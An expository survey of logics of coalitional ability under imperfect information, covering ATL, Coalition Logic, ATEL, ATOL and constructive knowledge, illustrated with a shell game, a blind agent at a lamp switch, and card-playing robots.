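# Group knowledge and what coalitions can enforce in concurrent games with imperfect information

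## Concurrent games, partial observation and three kinds of group knowledge

Logics of strategic ability are formal languages for stating what a group of agents can bring about whatever the other agents do. Computer scientists developed them in the late 1990s to describe systems whose parts act independently, such as a train and the controller of a railway gate. Game theorists had already spent years studying the same kind of power among voters in committees. The earliest of these logics assume that every agent always sees the whole state of the game, but card players and processors on a network see only part of it. In such settings, a coalition (any set of agents acting toward a goal) may hold all the information it needs and still fail, because one member has the information and another has to act on it.

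What a coalition can enforce depends on the sense in which it knows the relevant facts. Its members may know something only by pooling what each has seen. Every member may know it separately. Or it may be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

### Game structures and histories

The usual model is the concurrent game structure, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman defined in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (first version 1997, full version 2002). A structure has a finite set N of agents, a finite set of states, and a list of the basic facts that hold in each state. In every state, each agent has at least one available action. All agents choose at once, and a transition function assigns exactly one next state to each combination of choices, so the next state can depend on every agent's choice. With a single agent, the structure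 reduces to an ordinary transition graph.

Partial observation adds to the game an equivalence relation on states for each agent, which links the states that the agent cannot tell apart. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel, 2015) also requires each agent to have the same actions available in any two states that look alike to her. Otherwise she could tell the states apart by her available actions. Alur and colleagues instead gave each agent a set of observable facts, so that two states look alike to her when those facts are the same in both.

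A history is a finite record of play: a starting state, the actions everyone took, the next state, and so on up to the present. An agent with perfect recall remembers everything she has observed so far. For such an agent a, Jiang and colleagues count two histories h and h′ as alike, written h ≈_a h′, when they have the same length, their states, taken in order, are pairwise indistinguishable for a, and a took the same action at every step. The first condition means that every agent knows how many steps have passed. The third makes the definition stricter than in most logics of this family, which usually compare only states. It matters when two actions have the same effect. If an agent can move from q to r either by pushing or by pulling, she could not tell from the states alone which she had just done. She still learns about the others' actions only from the resulting states.

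### The shell game

Jiang and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a small game that will serve as the running example. It has three players, a shuffler s and two guessers, g1 and g2. In the first round the shuffler puts a ball under the left or the right shell while the guessers wait. In the second round g2 picks a shell while the other two wait. The guessers win if g2 picks the shell with the ball under it.

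The game needs only five states. Play starts in q_0 and moves to q_L or q_R according to where the shuffler puts the ball. From there a correct pick leads to q_win and a wrong one to q_lose, and the game stays in whichever of these it reaches. Guesser g1 watches the shuffler and can tell all five states apart. Guesser g2 cannot tell q_L from q_R but can distinguish every other pair.

Let h_L be the one-step history in which the ball went left, and h_R the one in which it went right. They look the same to g2 because both have length one, start in q_0 and end in states that look the same to him, and he waited in both. They look different to g1 because their last states do.

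### What a group knows

The vocabulary for group knowledge comes from the study of distributed systems, in which each processor has only its own memory and the messages that reach it. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) credits John McCarthy with showing, in 1978, why common knowledge matters to artificial intelligence. It credits Halpern and Moses with doing the same for distributed computing in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), which they first presented in 1984.

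Agent a knows φ at a history h, written K_a φ, when φ holds at every history that a cannot tell apart from h. Since h is one of these histories, whatever an agent knows is true. This definition extends to a group A in several ways, three of which recur in the literature on coalitions.

- Distributed knowledge, D_A φ: φ holds at every history that no member of A can tell apart from h. The relation for the group is the intersection of the members' relations, so a single member who can rule a history out rules it out for the group.
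- General knowledge, E_A φ: every member of A knows φ. The relation is the union of the members' relations, and one member who considers a counterexample possible is enough to defeat it.
- Common knowledge, C_A φ: every member knows φ, every member knows that every member knows φ, and so on without end. The relation is the transitive closure of the union. In other words, φ holds at every history that one can reach from h in finitely many steps, where each step goes from one history to another that looks the same to some member.

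Halpern and Moses originally called D_A "implicit knowledge". They show that it is what a single agent would know if it had all the members' views. Common knowledge implies general knowledge, which implies that some member knows, which implies distributed knowledge, which implies truth. All of these notions are equivalent if all processors read one shared memory and their knowledge is based on its contents, but they differ in a network where each processor has its own memory.

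The intersection of equivalence relations is an equivalence relation, and so is the transitive closure of their union. The union itself is often not transitive, so a group can have general knowledge of φ without having general knowledge that it does. Adding a member to a group never reduces its distributed knowledge and never increases its general or common knowledge, since the new member must also know whatever is generally or commonly known.

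In the shell game, suppose the shuffler has put the ball on the left, so the history is h_L. The table shows what each guesser knows and what the pair knows.

| Fact | g1 knows | g2 knows | Distributed in the pair | General | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball is under the left shell | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| The ball is under one of the two shells | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| g1 knows which shell has the ball | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

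The first row follows from the relations. Guesser g2 considers h_R possible, where the ball is on the right, so he does not know where it is and the pair has neither general nor common knowledge of its location. The intersection of the two relations leaves only h_L, so the pair has distributed knowledge of the location. The third row holds because g1 knows the location in both h_L and h_R. The pair therefore has common knowledge that g1 knows the location, and also that g2 does not.

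General and common knowledge coincide for this pair, because one step from h_L already reaches every history that any number of steps can reach. Separating them takes a longer chain, and Halpern and Moses use the muddy children puzzle. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's, so both know the fact m that at least one child is muddy. But Alice considers it possible that she is clean, in which case Bob would see no mud and would consider it possible that nobody is muddy. So Alice does not know that Bob knows m. When their father announces m aloud, he removes the possibility that both are clean, and m becomes common knowledge. He then asks repeatedly whether either child can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time and yes the second. If he had told each child m privately, neither could ever have worked it out.

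The same paper has the first precise link between a kind of group knowledge and a kind of group action. Two generals on separate hills win if they attack together, and an attack by one alone fails. They can communicate only by a messenger who may get lost, and each will attack only if he is sure that the other will. Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough. With no messages, the second general does not know the plan. Now suppose that k messages are too few but k+1 are enough. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the receiver must attack whether or not it arrives. The last message was then unnecessary, so k messages would have been enough, which is a contradiction. Each delivery adds at most one layer of "he knows that I know", while a guaranteed simultaneous attack needs all the layers at once. The argument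 depends on the unreliable messenger and the demand for certainty, and it does not carry over to goals that one member can reach alone once he has the right information.

### What a coalition can enforce when everyone sees the state

The logics of ability began with games of perfect information. Alur and colleagues introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which has an operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ for each coalition A, read "A can enforce that". A strategy for an agent is a function that assigns an available action to every finite sequence of states. A joint strategy gives one such function to each member of A. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ holds in a state if A has a joint strategy such that φ is true in every play compatible with it, whatever the agents outside A do. Three temporal operators express goals. ○φ means that φ holds in the next state, □φ that φ holds now and in every later state, and φ U ψ that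 ψ holds now or at some later point and φ holds until then. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, is short for "true until φ".

Operators can nest, as in the railway example of Alur and colleagues. There the formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□((out ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩□out) means that whenever the train is outside the gate without permission to enter, the controller can keep it out forever. The operator ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩, for the empty coalition, means "in every possible play", since a coalition with no members can enforce only what happens whatever the players do. The operator ⟨⟨N⟩⟩, for the coalition of all players, means that some play has the property.

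The order of the quantifiers matters because the coalition fixes its strategy before the others respond. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment, and the first wins if the coins agree. Neither player can enforce a win, although either could if she saw the other's coin before choosing. Both players know the state, so the inability comes from simultaneous choice alone. In the shell game, by contrast, the shuffler has finished before g2 starts, so a guesser who could see everything would win every time.

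Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, proposed a separate logic for what coalitions can do in one round of play. It is known as Coalition Logic, and its formula [A]φ has the same meaning as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ. Its laws are short enough to state in full. For all coalitions A and B:

1. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○⊤ and ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩○⊥: every coalition can enforce what is bound to be true, and none can enforce a contradiction.
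2. If φ implies ψ, then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ implies ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○ψ (outcome monotonicity).
3. If A and B have no member in common, then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ ∧ ⟨⟨B⟩⟩○ψ → ⟨⟨A∪B⟩⟩○(φ ∧ ψ) (superadditivity).
4. ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○¬φ → ⟨⟨N⟩⟩○φ: if ¬φ is not inevitable, then all the agents together can bring φ about.

Superadditivity is the most important property. It holds because two disjoint groups can each play their own actions, and the resulting state has to satisfy both guarantees. The groups must be disjoint. In state q_L, for example, a fully sighted g2 can enforce a win and can enforce a loss, but he can't enforce both at once because he has only one pick.

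Two further laws follow. Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, derives coalition monotonicity, the principle that a larger coalition can enforce at least as much as a smaller one it contains. Suppose A can enforce φ and B contains A. The members of B outside A can enforce ⊤, so by superadditivity B can enforce φ ∧ ⊤, which is φ. The other law, regularity, states that if A can enforce φ, then the agents outside A cannot enforce ¬φ. Otherwise all agents together could enforce φ ∧ ¬φ, which contradicts the first law. The converse of regularity fails in matching pennies, where neither player can enforce a win.

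Pauly offers a case against coalition monotonicity as a description of real teams, in which a side of football-playing robots can win until a broken robot joins and blocks the opponents' goal. He adds that a different model of the example may avoid the violation, and a concurrent game structure does. Before it joins, the broken robot is among "the others", and a team that can enforce a win must win whatever the others do. If the broken robot can stop the team by standing in the way, the team never had the ability to enforce a win. This defence works only because ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ requires only that suitable strategies exist. Once ability also requires that the members know something, adding a member who knows less can cause the coalition to lose its ability.

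Together with ordinary propositional reasoning, these laws are complete, meaning that every formula of Coalition Logic that holds in all games can be derived from them. Pauly also argued that any assignment of powers to coalitions that obeys these laws comes from some actual game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) reports a later correction by Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini. If there are infinitely many outcomes, the assignment must also meet an extra condition: whenever all agents together can force the outcome into a set, they can force it to be some particular member of that set. The correction does not affect finite games, and the extra condition does not change which formulas of Coalition Logic are valid, so the completeness result stands.

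Longer goals reduce to single steps. For every coalition A,

⟨⟨A⟩⟩□φ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○⟨⟨A⟩⟩□φ

⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) ↔ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ))

The first law holds from left to right because if a coalition can keep φ true for ever, φ is true now, and after the first move of the coalition's strategy the rest of that strategy still works. From right to left, the coalition makes one move into a state from which it can maintain φ, observes which state it has reached, and continues with a strategy that works from there. This direction uses perfect information, because the members must recognise the state to choose the right continuation. Under partial observation they may be unable to, and the laws then fail in the form given here.

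Each equivalence, read as an equation about sets of states, has more than one solution. For instance, the empty set always solves the first. Alur and colleagues therefore identify ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□φ with the largest solution of its equation and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) with the smallest. The smallest is the right choice for "until" because a larger solution could include states from which φ holds forever and ψ never does.

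### Checking a game by algorithm

Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a given finite game satisfies a given formula. *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) traces the method to 1981 work by Clarke and Emerson and by Queille and Sifakis on the correctness of computer systems. For ATL, the algorithm follows from the step-by-step laws. Its basic operation finds, for a coalition A and a set X of states, the states from which A can force the next state into X. To evaluate ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ, the algorithm starts with the states where φ holds, adds the states from which A can force the next state into the set, and repeats until there are no new states to add.

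On the shell game, the algorithm takes three rounds to find the states from which g2 alone can eventually win. It starts with q_win. It then adds q_L and q_R, because g2 can pick left in the first and right in the second. Finally it adds q_0, because every move by the shuffler leads to q_L or q_R. It never adds q_lose. By this computation g2 can win from the start without any help, which is true if he can see through the shells. Under the rules, however, he cannot tell q_L from q_R, so he cannot follow a strategy that requires a different action in each. The solution is to allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action wherever the agent has the same information.

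Alur and colleagues prove that, with perfect information, ATL model checking takes time proportional to m·ℓ, where m is the number of transitions in the game and ℓ is the length of the formula. This bound makes the method look somewhat more practical than it is, because a short description of a system, with a few dozen yes-or-no variables, can generate a huge number of states. Model checking takes far more computation for the richer logic ATL*, which allows temporal operators to combine freely behind a single ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

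Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources they need as the input grows. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP those whose proposed solutions one can verify in polynomial time. Δ₂ᵖ allows a polynomial-time algorithm to consult a solver for NP problems along the way. PSPACE limits memory to a polynomial amount and leaves time free. EXPTIME allows exponential time, and 2EXPTIME allows a time bound with an exponential in the exponent. Each class includes the ones before it:

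P ⊆ NP ⊆ Δ₂ᵖ ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME ⊆ 2EXPTIME

Nonelementary problems are harder than these, and no tower of exponentials of fixed height is enough to bound them. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Model checking is P-complete for ATL and 2EXPTIME-complete for ATL*. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, proved that deciding whether a formula of Coalition Logic is true in at least one game is PSPACE-complete.

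A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the correct answer on every input after finitely many steps. In the article that introduced ATL's fast algorithm, Alur and colleagues also report that ATL model checking is undecidable for cooperating agents who remember the past and each see only part of the state.

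## 2002 to 2007: knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which one to use

ATL formulas can state what a coalition can enforce, but not what anyone knows. In *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals* (2002), van der Hoek and Wooldridge added the operators K_a, D_A, E_A and C_A to ATL to get alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL). They wanted to plan for goals that concern knowledge, and they treated planning as model checking, where a plan exists if the game satisfies the right formula. Their longer account, *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* (2003), uses formulas such as K_aφ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇K_bφ, which means that whenever a knows φ, she can ensure that b eventually knows it too. ATEL can also link group knowledge to group power. It can express, for example, that a group can bring about one thing exactly when another is common knowledge among its members, as Wooldridge and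 van der Hoek note in *Time, Knowledge, and Cooperation* (2002).

ATEL keeps the earlier meaning of each kind of operator, except that knowledge is now defined over states instead of histories. The relation q ~_a q′ means that agent a cannot tell q from q′. A strategy is still any function that picks available actions, even if it picks different actions in states that look the same to the agent. Problems arise when a knowledge operator precedes a strategic one.

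### A blind agent and a light switch

Herzig and Troquard (2006) give a two-state example of the problem in *Knowing How to Play*. A blind agent a is in a room with a lamp and cannot tell whether it is on or off. He can toggle the switch or do nothing. If the lamp is off, toggling ensures light in the next state, and if it is on, doing nothing does. So ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○light holds in both states he considers possible, which makes the ATEL formula K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩○light true. He knows that he can ensure light, but not which action will do it.

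*A Normal Simulation of Coalition Logic and an Epistemic Extension* (Broersen, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) replaces the switch with a button that turns the lamp on and never turns it off. A blind person in this room can get light by pushing the button. The ATEL formula is true in both cases, so it does not distinguish someone who can get light on purpose from someone who can only get it by luck.

No ATEL formula can express that an agent knows which strategy to use. Jamroga and Ågotnes prove this in *Constructive Knowledge* (2007) with a game that has two pairs of states, where one agent cannot tell apart the two states within each pair. The same action wins in both states of one pair, but the winning action differs between the states of the other. The agent can reach the same outcomes from all four states, and every ATEL formula is either true in all four or false in all four.

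The same problem arises for groups. Herzig and Troquard describe two blind agents, each with a switch, and a lamp that is on exactly when both switches are in the same position. In ATEL, the two agents have common knowledge that together they can ensure the lamp is on, but they could not work out what to do even after a long conversation.

### Uniform strategies are only half of the repair

The obvious first step is to allow only uniform strategies, because nobody could follow the others. Each coalition member a must choose the same action in any two states it cannot tell apart, so q ~_a q′ must imply s_a(q) = s_a(q′), where s_a is a's strategy.

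Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate the effect of requiring uniform strategies with an example about a banker and a robber. The banker sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1 and walks away. The robber then types a digit, and a wrong digit locks him in the vault. In ATEL he can open the safe from the start, using the strategy "if the code is 0, type 0; if it is 1, type 1". That strategy is not uniform, because it has him type different digits in situations he cannot tell apart. No uniform strategy guarantees success from the start.

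But suppose the banker has just set the code to 1. The strategy "type 1 whatever the code is" is uniform, and it opens the safe from this state. So the robber still has a winning strategy, and he knows that he has one, because "type 0" would work if the code were 0. In general, requiring uniformity does not change what a coalition can enforce in a single step from a given state, because the coalition makes only one decision. The blind agent's formula K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩○light therefore stays true.

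What remains is the order of two quantifiers. Philosophers of language distinguish knowledge de dicto from knowledge de re, roughly as knowing that someone in the building has the key differs from knowing who has it. Applied to strategies, the distinction is this:

- De dicto: for every state q′ with q ~_a q′, there is a uniform strategy for a that guarantees φ from q′.
- De re: there is a uniform strategy for a that, for every state q′ with q ~_a q′, guarantees φ from q′.

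The blind agent at the switch has a strategy de dicto, and the one at the button has a strategy de re. Jamroga and Ågotnes, who build on a 2004 article by Jamroga and van der Hoek, place these on a scale of four levels, each of which implies the next:

1. The agent has an executable winning strategy and knows which it is. The person at the button is in this position.
2. The agent knows that some executable winning strategy exists. The person at the switch is in this position.
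3. An executable winning strategy exists, but the agent may not know it. This would be true of the person at the switch if the lamp worked but, for all he knew, might be broken.
4. The agent might happen to act in a way that succeeds, though no executable strategy describes that behaviour. The robber is in this position before the banker sets the code.

ATEL expresses only the fourth level. With uniform strategies, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ expresses the third and K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ the second, but neither formula expresses the first. Requiring only uniform strategies has an odd consequence in the shell game. At q_0, guesser g2 has no uniform strategy that guarantees a win, because he must pick the same shell in q_L and q_R and the shuffler may use the other one. One move later he has such a strategy, since "pick left" wins from q_L and "pick right" wins from q_R. He gains the ability by waiting, without learning anything.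 This breaks one of the step-by-step laws of ATL, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ, because at q_0 the right side is true for g2 and the left side is false. If ability requires a strategy de re, g2 lacks it in q_L and q_R as well, so he no longer gains it by waiting.

### Memory, and the states from which a strategy must work

In 2004, Schobbens proposed treating information and memory as independent choices. This gives four versions of ATL, which logicians still label with his letters: I or i for perfect or imperfect information, and R or r for perfect or no recall.

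| | Perfect recall | No recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | IR: any function from histories to actions | Ir: any function from states to actions |
| Imperfect information | iR: a function from histories to actions that gives the same action for histories that look the same | ir: a function from states to actions that gives the same action for states that look the same |

The original ATL uses the IR semantics. The Ir semantics makes exactly the same ATL formulas true, because a coalition that sees the state needs no memory to achieve "next", "always" or "until" goals. The two semantics differ for the richer ATL*.

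Memory starts to matter once agents see only part of the state. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a company in a market that passes from bad times to good times for small firms, then to domination by a few large firms, and back to bad times. Its managers cannot tell these phases apart. Starting production always fails in bad times, and in each of the other phases a different kind of production succeeds. In bad times, the right plan is to wait for one period and then start the kind that suits small firms. A manager with perfect recall can follow this plan because she knows how many periods have passed, but a manager with no memory must do the same thing in both periods because they look the same to her. Bulling and Jamroga (2013), in *Comparing variants of strategic ability*, later examined how such differences in information and memory affect the general properties of games. Earlier work had mostly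 focused on model checking instead.

Schobbens's letters don't specify where the strategy has to succeed. Belardinelli's *A Logic of Knowledge and Strategies with Imperfect Information* contrasts the two main answers. Alur and colleagues require success only from the actual state, which is now called objective ability. Schobbens requires success from every state that looks the same as the actual one, which is called subjective ability. When the ball is under the left shell, g2 has the objective ability to win but not the subjective ability.

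Objective ability fits a designer who knows the initial state and writes the agents' programs, since the agents only have to be able to execute them. Subjective ability fits agents who must choose their own plan. For a single agent, subjective ability is the same as having a strategy de re.

For a coalition, "looks the same" is ambiguous. Schobbens requires one uniform joint strategy that succeeds from every state that at least one member cannot distinguish from the actual one. His definition therefore requires general knowledge, meaning that every member knows this particular joint strategy will work. This is the simplest definition to write down, but the idea of an executable plan does not require it.

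### Which members have to know the strategy

Jamroga and van der Hoek made the choice explicit in 2004. In their alternating-time temporal observational logic (ATOL), the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_K(Γ) φ means that coalition A has a uniform memoryless strategy to enforce φ and that the agents in Γ can identify it, where K stands for one of the three kinds of group knowledge. In the notation of Jamroga and Ågotnes, the clause for one step is:

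q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_K(Γ) ○φ if and only if there is a uniform joint strategy S_A such that, for every state q′ with q ~_Γ^K q′, every play from q′ that follows S_A satisfies φ at its second state.

The relation ~_Γ^K defines the chosen kind of group knowledge for Γ. The group Γ need not be the coalition, or even overlap with it. Schobbens's operator for coalitions is the special case ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_E(A).

Suppose the ball in the shell game is under the left shell (state q_L) and the goal is for the pair {g1, g2} to win in the next step. Since g1 can only wait, a uniform joint strategy is a single pick by g2, which must be the same in q_L and q_R.

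| Kind of group knowledge | States to consider | Does the pair know that a winning strategy exists? | Does the pair know which one wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | q_L | yes | yes: g2 picks left |
| General | q_L and q_R | yes | no |
| Common | q_L and q_R | yes | no |

The third column concerns knowledge de dicto, and every entry is positive because some uniform strategy wins from q_L and some uniform strategy wins from q_R. So the pair has the strongest kind of group knowledge that it can win, but only the weakest kind of group knowledge of how to win. Guesser g1 can also identify the winning strategy alone, so ⟨⟨{g1, g2}⟩⟩_K(g1) ○win is true.

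The verdicts depend on which guesser acts. If the guessers swap roles, so that g1 picks and g2 waits, the strategy "g1 picks the shell where she saw the ball go" is uniform and wins from both q_L and q_R. The pair has common knowledge of a winning strategy, although g2 still does not know where the ball is. Jiang and colleagues say that in this swapped game the pair loses an ability that g1 has alone, but under the clause above the pair keeps it. Such a loss can occur in other games, when a new member considers possible some state from which the strategy fails.

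At q_0, before the shuffler moves, the pair lacks even distributed knowledge of a winning strategy. Everyone knows the state, but g2 will have to make the same pick in q_L and q_R, because combining what the members know at the start does not let g2 use what g1 sees later. The pair could win by meeting to share what they know once the ball is in place, so the nested formula ⟨⟨{g1, g2}⟩⟩_D({g1, g2}) ○⟨⟨{g1, g2}⟩⟩_D({g1, g2}) ○win is true at q_0. Between 2008 and 2010, logicians went further and considered pooled strategies, in which each member's action may depend on everyone's observations throughout the game.

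General and common knowledge of a strategy coincide in this example. To show that they can differ, Jamroga and Ågotnes use a card game for two robots, a and b, with an ace, a king and a queen. Each robot gets one card and sees only its own. Normally the ace beats the king and the queen, and the king beats the queen. Robot a may keep its card or swap it for the one left in the deck. At the same time, robot b may change the ranking so that the queen beats the ace, or leave it alone. Both robots win if a ends up with the better card.

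Suppose that a has the ace and b has the queen. Robot a considers it possible that b has the king, and b considers it possible that a has the king. The robots win in all three of these deals if a keeps its card and b leaves the ranking alone, so both know the same winning strategy. They do not have common knowledge of any winning strategy, because it would have to win in all six possible deals. Each of the six can be reached from the actual deal through a chain in which every deal looks the same as the next to one robot or the other. In two of the six, a has the queen. If b has the king, a must swap, and if b has the ace, a must keep the queen while b changes the ranking. Robot a cannot tell these two deals apart, so no uniform strategy wins in both.

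### What each kind of knowledge demands in practice

The kinds of knowledge correspond to different ways of organising a team. Jamroga and Ågotnes replace the single robber with a gang. If the robbers can discuss the plan first, distributed knowledge of a winning strategy is enough, because they can work out the strategy together. If the gang has a boss who gives orders, only the boss needs to know the strategy, as when g1 tells g2 "left". If the robbers must coordinate without communicating, they need common knowledge of the strategy, so that each can identify it and count on the others to do the same.

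The knowledge may also come from agents outside the coalition. In the market example, one consultant can recognise domination by large firms and another can recognise bad times. When the market favours small firms, neither consultant alone can tell the company what to do. If they pool their knowledge, they can rule out the other two phases and identify the right kind of production. In ATOL's terms, the company c can succeed with the distributed knowledge of a group to which it does not belong.

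General knowledge does not fit any of these arrangements quite as well, although Schobbens's semantics, the simplest of the proposals, uses it. In the card game each robot can identify a winning strategy, so neither needs a message to learn what works. But for all b knows, a may have the king and think that b might have the ace, and if b did have the ace, leaving the ranking alone would lose. General knowledge therefore guarantees that the plan succeeds if everybody follows it, but not that everybody expects the others to follow it.

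Even common knowledge may not be enough for a coalition to win if there are several winning strategies. Suppose two people win by pressing the same one of two identical buttons. They have common knowledge that "both press left" wins and that "both press right" wins, but neither can tell which one the other will follow. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* studies such cases, in which a coalition lacks a usable winning strategy only because its members cannot coordinate their individual actions. All the operators described here express whether some group can recognise one particular strategy as successful. The choice between equally good strategies is left to convention or prior agreement.

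Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues (2020) use a semantics in which a coalition's strategy must be common knowledge among its members. They prove that, under this semantics, two games satisfy the same formulas exactly when a suitable matching, called a bisimulation, connects their histories. No such theorem holds for the other versions of ATL with imperfect information that they consider.

### Constructive knowledge

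ATOL needs a separate strategic operator for every combination of coalition, kind of knowledge and group of knowers. Jamroga and Ågotnes wanted to express the same meanings by putting a simple knowledge operator in front of a simple ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. Ordinary knowledge operators cannot do this, because under K_a the formula that follows is evaluated separately in each possible state, so the strategy can differ from state to state. Jamroga and Ågotnes therefore evaluate formulas on sets of states. They call the new operators constructive knowledge because the knowers must be able to produce the strategy, just as a constructive proof that an object exists must show how to produce it.

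Let Q be a non-empty set of states. Write Q_A^D for the set of all states that the relation for A's distributed knowledge links to some state in Q, and Q_A^E and Q_A^C for the corresponding sets for general and common knowledge. All strategies are uniform and memoryless. The main clauses are:

- Q ⊨ p if p is true in every state of Q, for a basic fact p.
- Q ⊨ ¬φ if it is not the case that Q ⊨ φ, and Q ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if Q ⊨ φ and Q ⊨ ψ.
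- Q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ if A has a single joint strategy such that, for every play that starts in any state of Q and follows the strategy, {r} ⊨ φ, where r is the second state of the play. The clauses for □ and U are analogous.
- Q ⊨ D_Aφ if {r} ⊨ φ for each state r in Q_A^D separately.
- Q ⊨ 𝔻_Aφ if Q_A^D ⊨ φ.

The ordinary operators E_A and C_A and the constructive operators 𝔼_A and ℂ_A are defined in the same way, each with its own set. 𝕂_a is the constructive operator for a single agent a. A formula φ is true at a state q if {q} ⊨ φ.

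For the blind agent, K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩○light requires {q_on} ⊨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○light and {q_off} ⊨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○light, and both are true at the switch. The constructive formula 𝕂_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩○light requires {q_on, q_off} ⊨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○light, so one action must give light from both states. This is false at the switch and true at the button. In the shell game at q_L, 𝔻⟨⟨{g1, g2}⟩⟩○win is true, 𝔼⟨⟨{g1, g2}⟩⟩○win is false, and C⟨⟨{g1, g2}⟩⟩○win is true because C is the ordinary operator.

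Ordinary knowledge turns out to be a special case. To recover it one needs a formula that makes a set of states split up, so that φ is evaluated in each state separately. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(φ U φ) does this. The operator ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ covers every play that starts in Q. Along each play, "φ until φ" requires φ at the first state: either φ is already reached there, or it must hold there while the play is on its way to a later state with φ. Since a play starts from every state of Q, φ must hold at each of them separately. Conversely, if φ holds at each state of Q, every play meets the condition at once. Hence, for distributed knowledge,

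D_Aφ ↔ 𝔻_A⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(φ U φ)

and the same holds for the other kinds. The ordinary operators are therefore redundant in this language.

Combining operators gives finer distinctions. K_a𝕂_b⟨⟨b⟩⟩◇win means a knows that b knows how to win, whereas 𝕂_a𝕂_b⟨⟨b⟩⟩◇win means a can point to a strategy that b knows to be winning. Operators can also be repeated. The formula 𝔼_A𝔼_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ has no equivalent in ATOL, and the robot example shows that it differs from common knowledge. From the deal in which a has the ace and b the queen, two steps reach five of the six deals. One strategy wins in all five: a keeps an ace and swaps anything else, and b changes the ranking only if it has the ace. So 𝔼𝔼⟨⟨{a, b}⟩⟩○win is true. A third step reaches the deal in which a has the queen and b the ace, and no strategy wins in all six, so the corresponding formula with common knowledge is false.

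When formulas are evaluated on sets of states, constructive knowledge can be false, which no ordinary notion of knowledge allows. Suppose p is true at q but false at a look-alike state q′. Then {q, q′} ⊨ p fails, so {q, q′} ⊨ ¬p holds, and 𝕂_a¬p is true at q although ¬p is false there. Herzig and Troquard considered an earlier version of the proposal interesting but objected to its non-standard negation. Jamroga and Ågotnes answer that the anomaly disappears if one forbids negation directly inside a constructive operator, and that this loses no expressive power, since 𝕂_a¬φ is equivalent to ¬𝕂_aφ. The restriction removes only formulas that are hard to interpret, such as "a has constructive knowledge of being unable to achieve φ".

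### A rival route through logics of agency

Herzig and Troquard thought the repairs to ATEL had become too complicated, so they started instead from logics of "seeing to it that", or STIT, which philosophers of action had developed. In these logics, a formula [A]η means that the present choice of the agents in A ensures η whatever the others do. ATL can express only that a suitable choice is available. A STIT logic expresses the choice and its availability separately, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ becomes Poss [A]○φ, where Poss (a label used here to avoid confusion with "eventually") means "A could choose so that".

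Separating Poss from [a] leaves room for a knowledge operator between them. Poss K_a[a]○φ means that a could make a choice that she would know ensures φ, and K_a Poss [a]○φ means that she knows that some choice would ensure φ. The order of the operators thus expresses the de re and de dicto readings, respectively, and no formula has to refer to a set of states. However, the uncertainty relation must now link pairs of a state and a choice, so that the blind agent cannot distinguish toggling when the lamp is off from toggling when it is on.

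Herzig and Troquard use distributed knowledge for groups because a coalition consists of agents who deliberate together. Suppose one member cannot tell w_1 from w_2 and another cannot tell w_2 from w_3. Under common knowledge all three worlds remain possible, although at w_2 the two members could rule out w_1 and w_3 by talking. In Herzig and Troquard's example of a successful coalition, a blind agent can reach the switch and a lame agent can see the lamp. Together they know how to turn on the lamp, but the two blind agents with a switch each do not.

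In *A STIT-extension of ATL* (2006), Broersen, Herzig and Troquard reached the opposite conclusion for strategies that run over many steps. They hold that a group knowingly follows a strategy only if its members have common knowledge that they are doing so. Their example is two friends who plan to meet in Paris. Poss C_A[A]η thus describes a group that could commonly know that it is enforcing η, while C_A Poss [A]η describes one that commonly knows only that it could enforce η. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different stages of joint action. Distributed knowledge is enough for the members to find a plan when they meet, but they need common knowledge of it once they have separated. Broersen, Herzig and Troquard also defend ATEL's K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ as a correct way to express that a knows that a strategy exists, and say the mistake was to read more into it.

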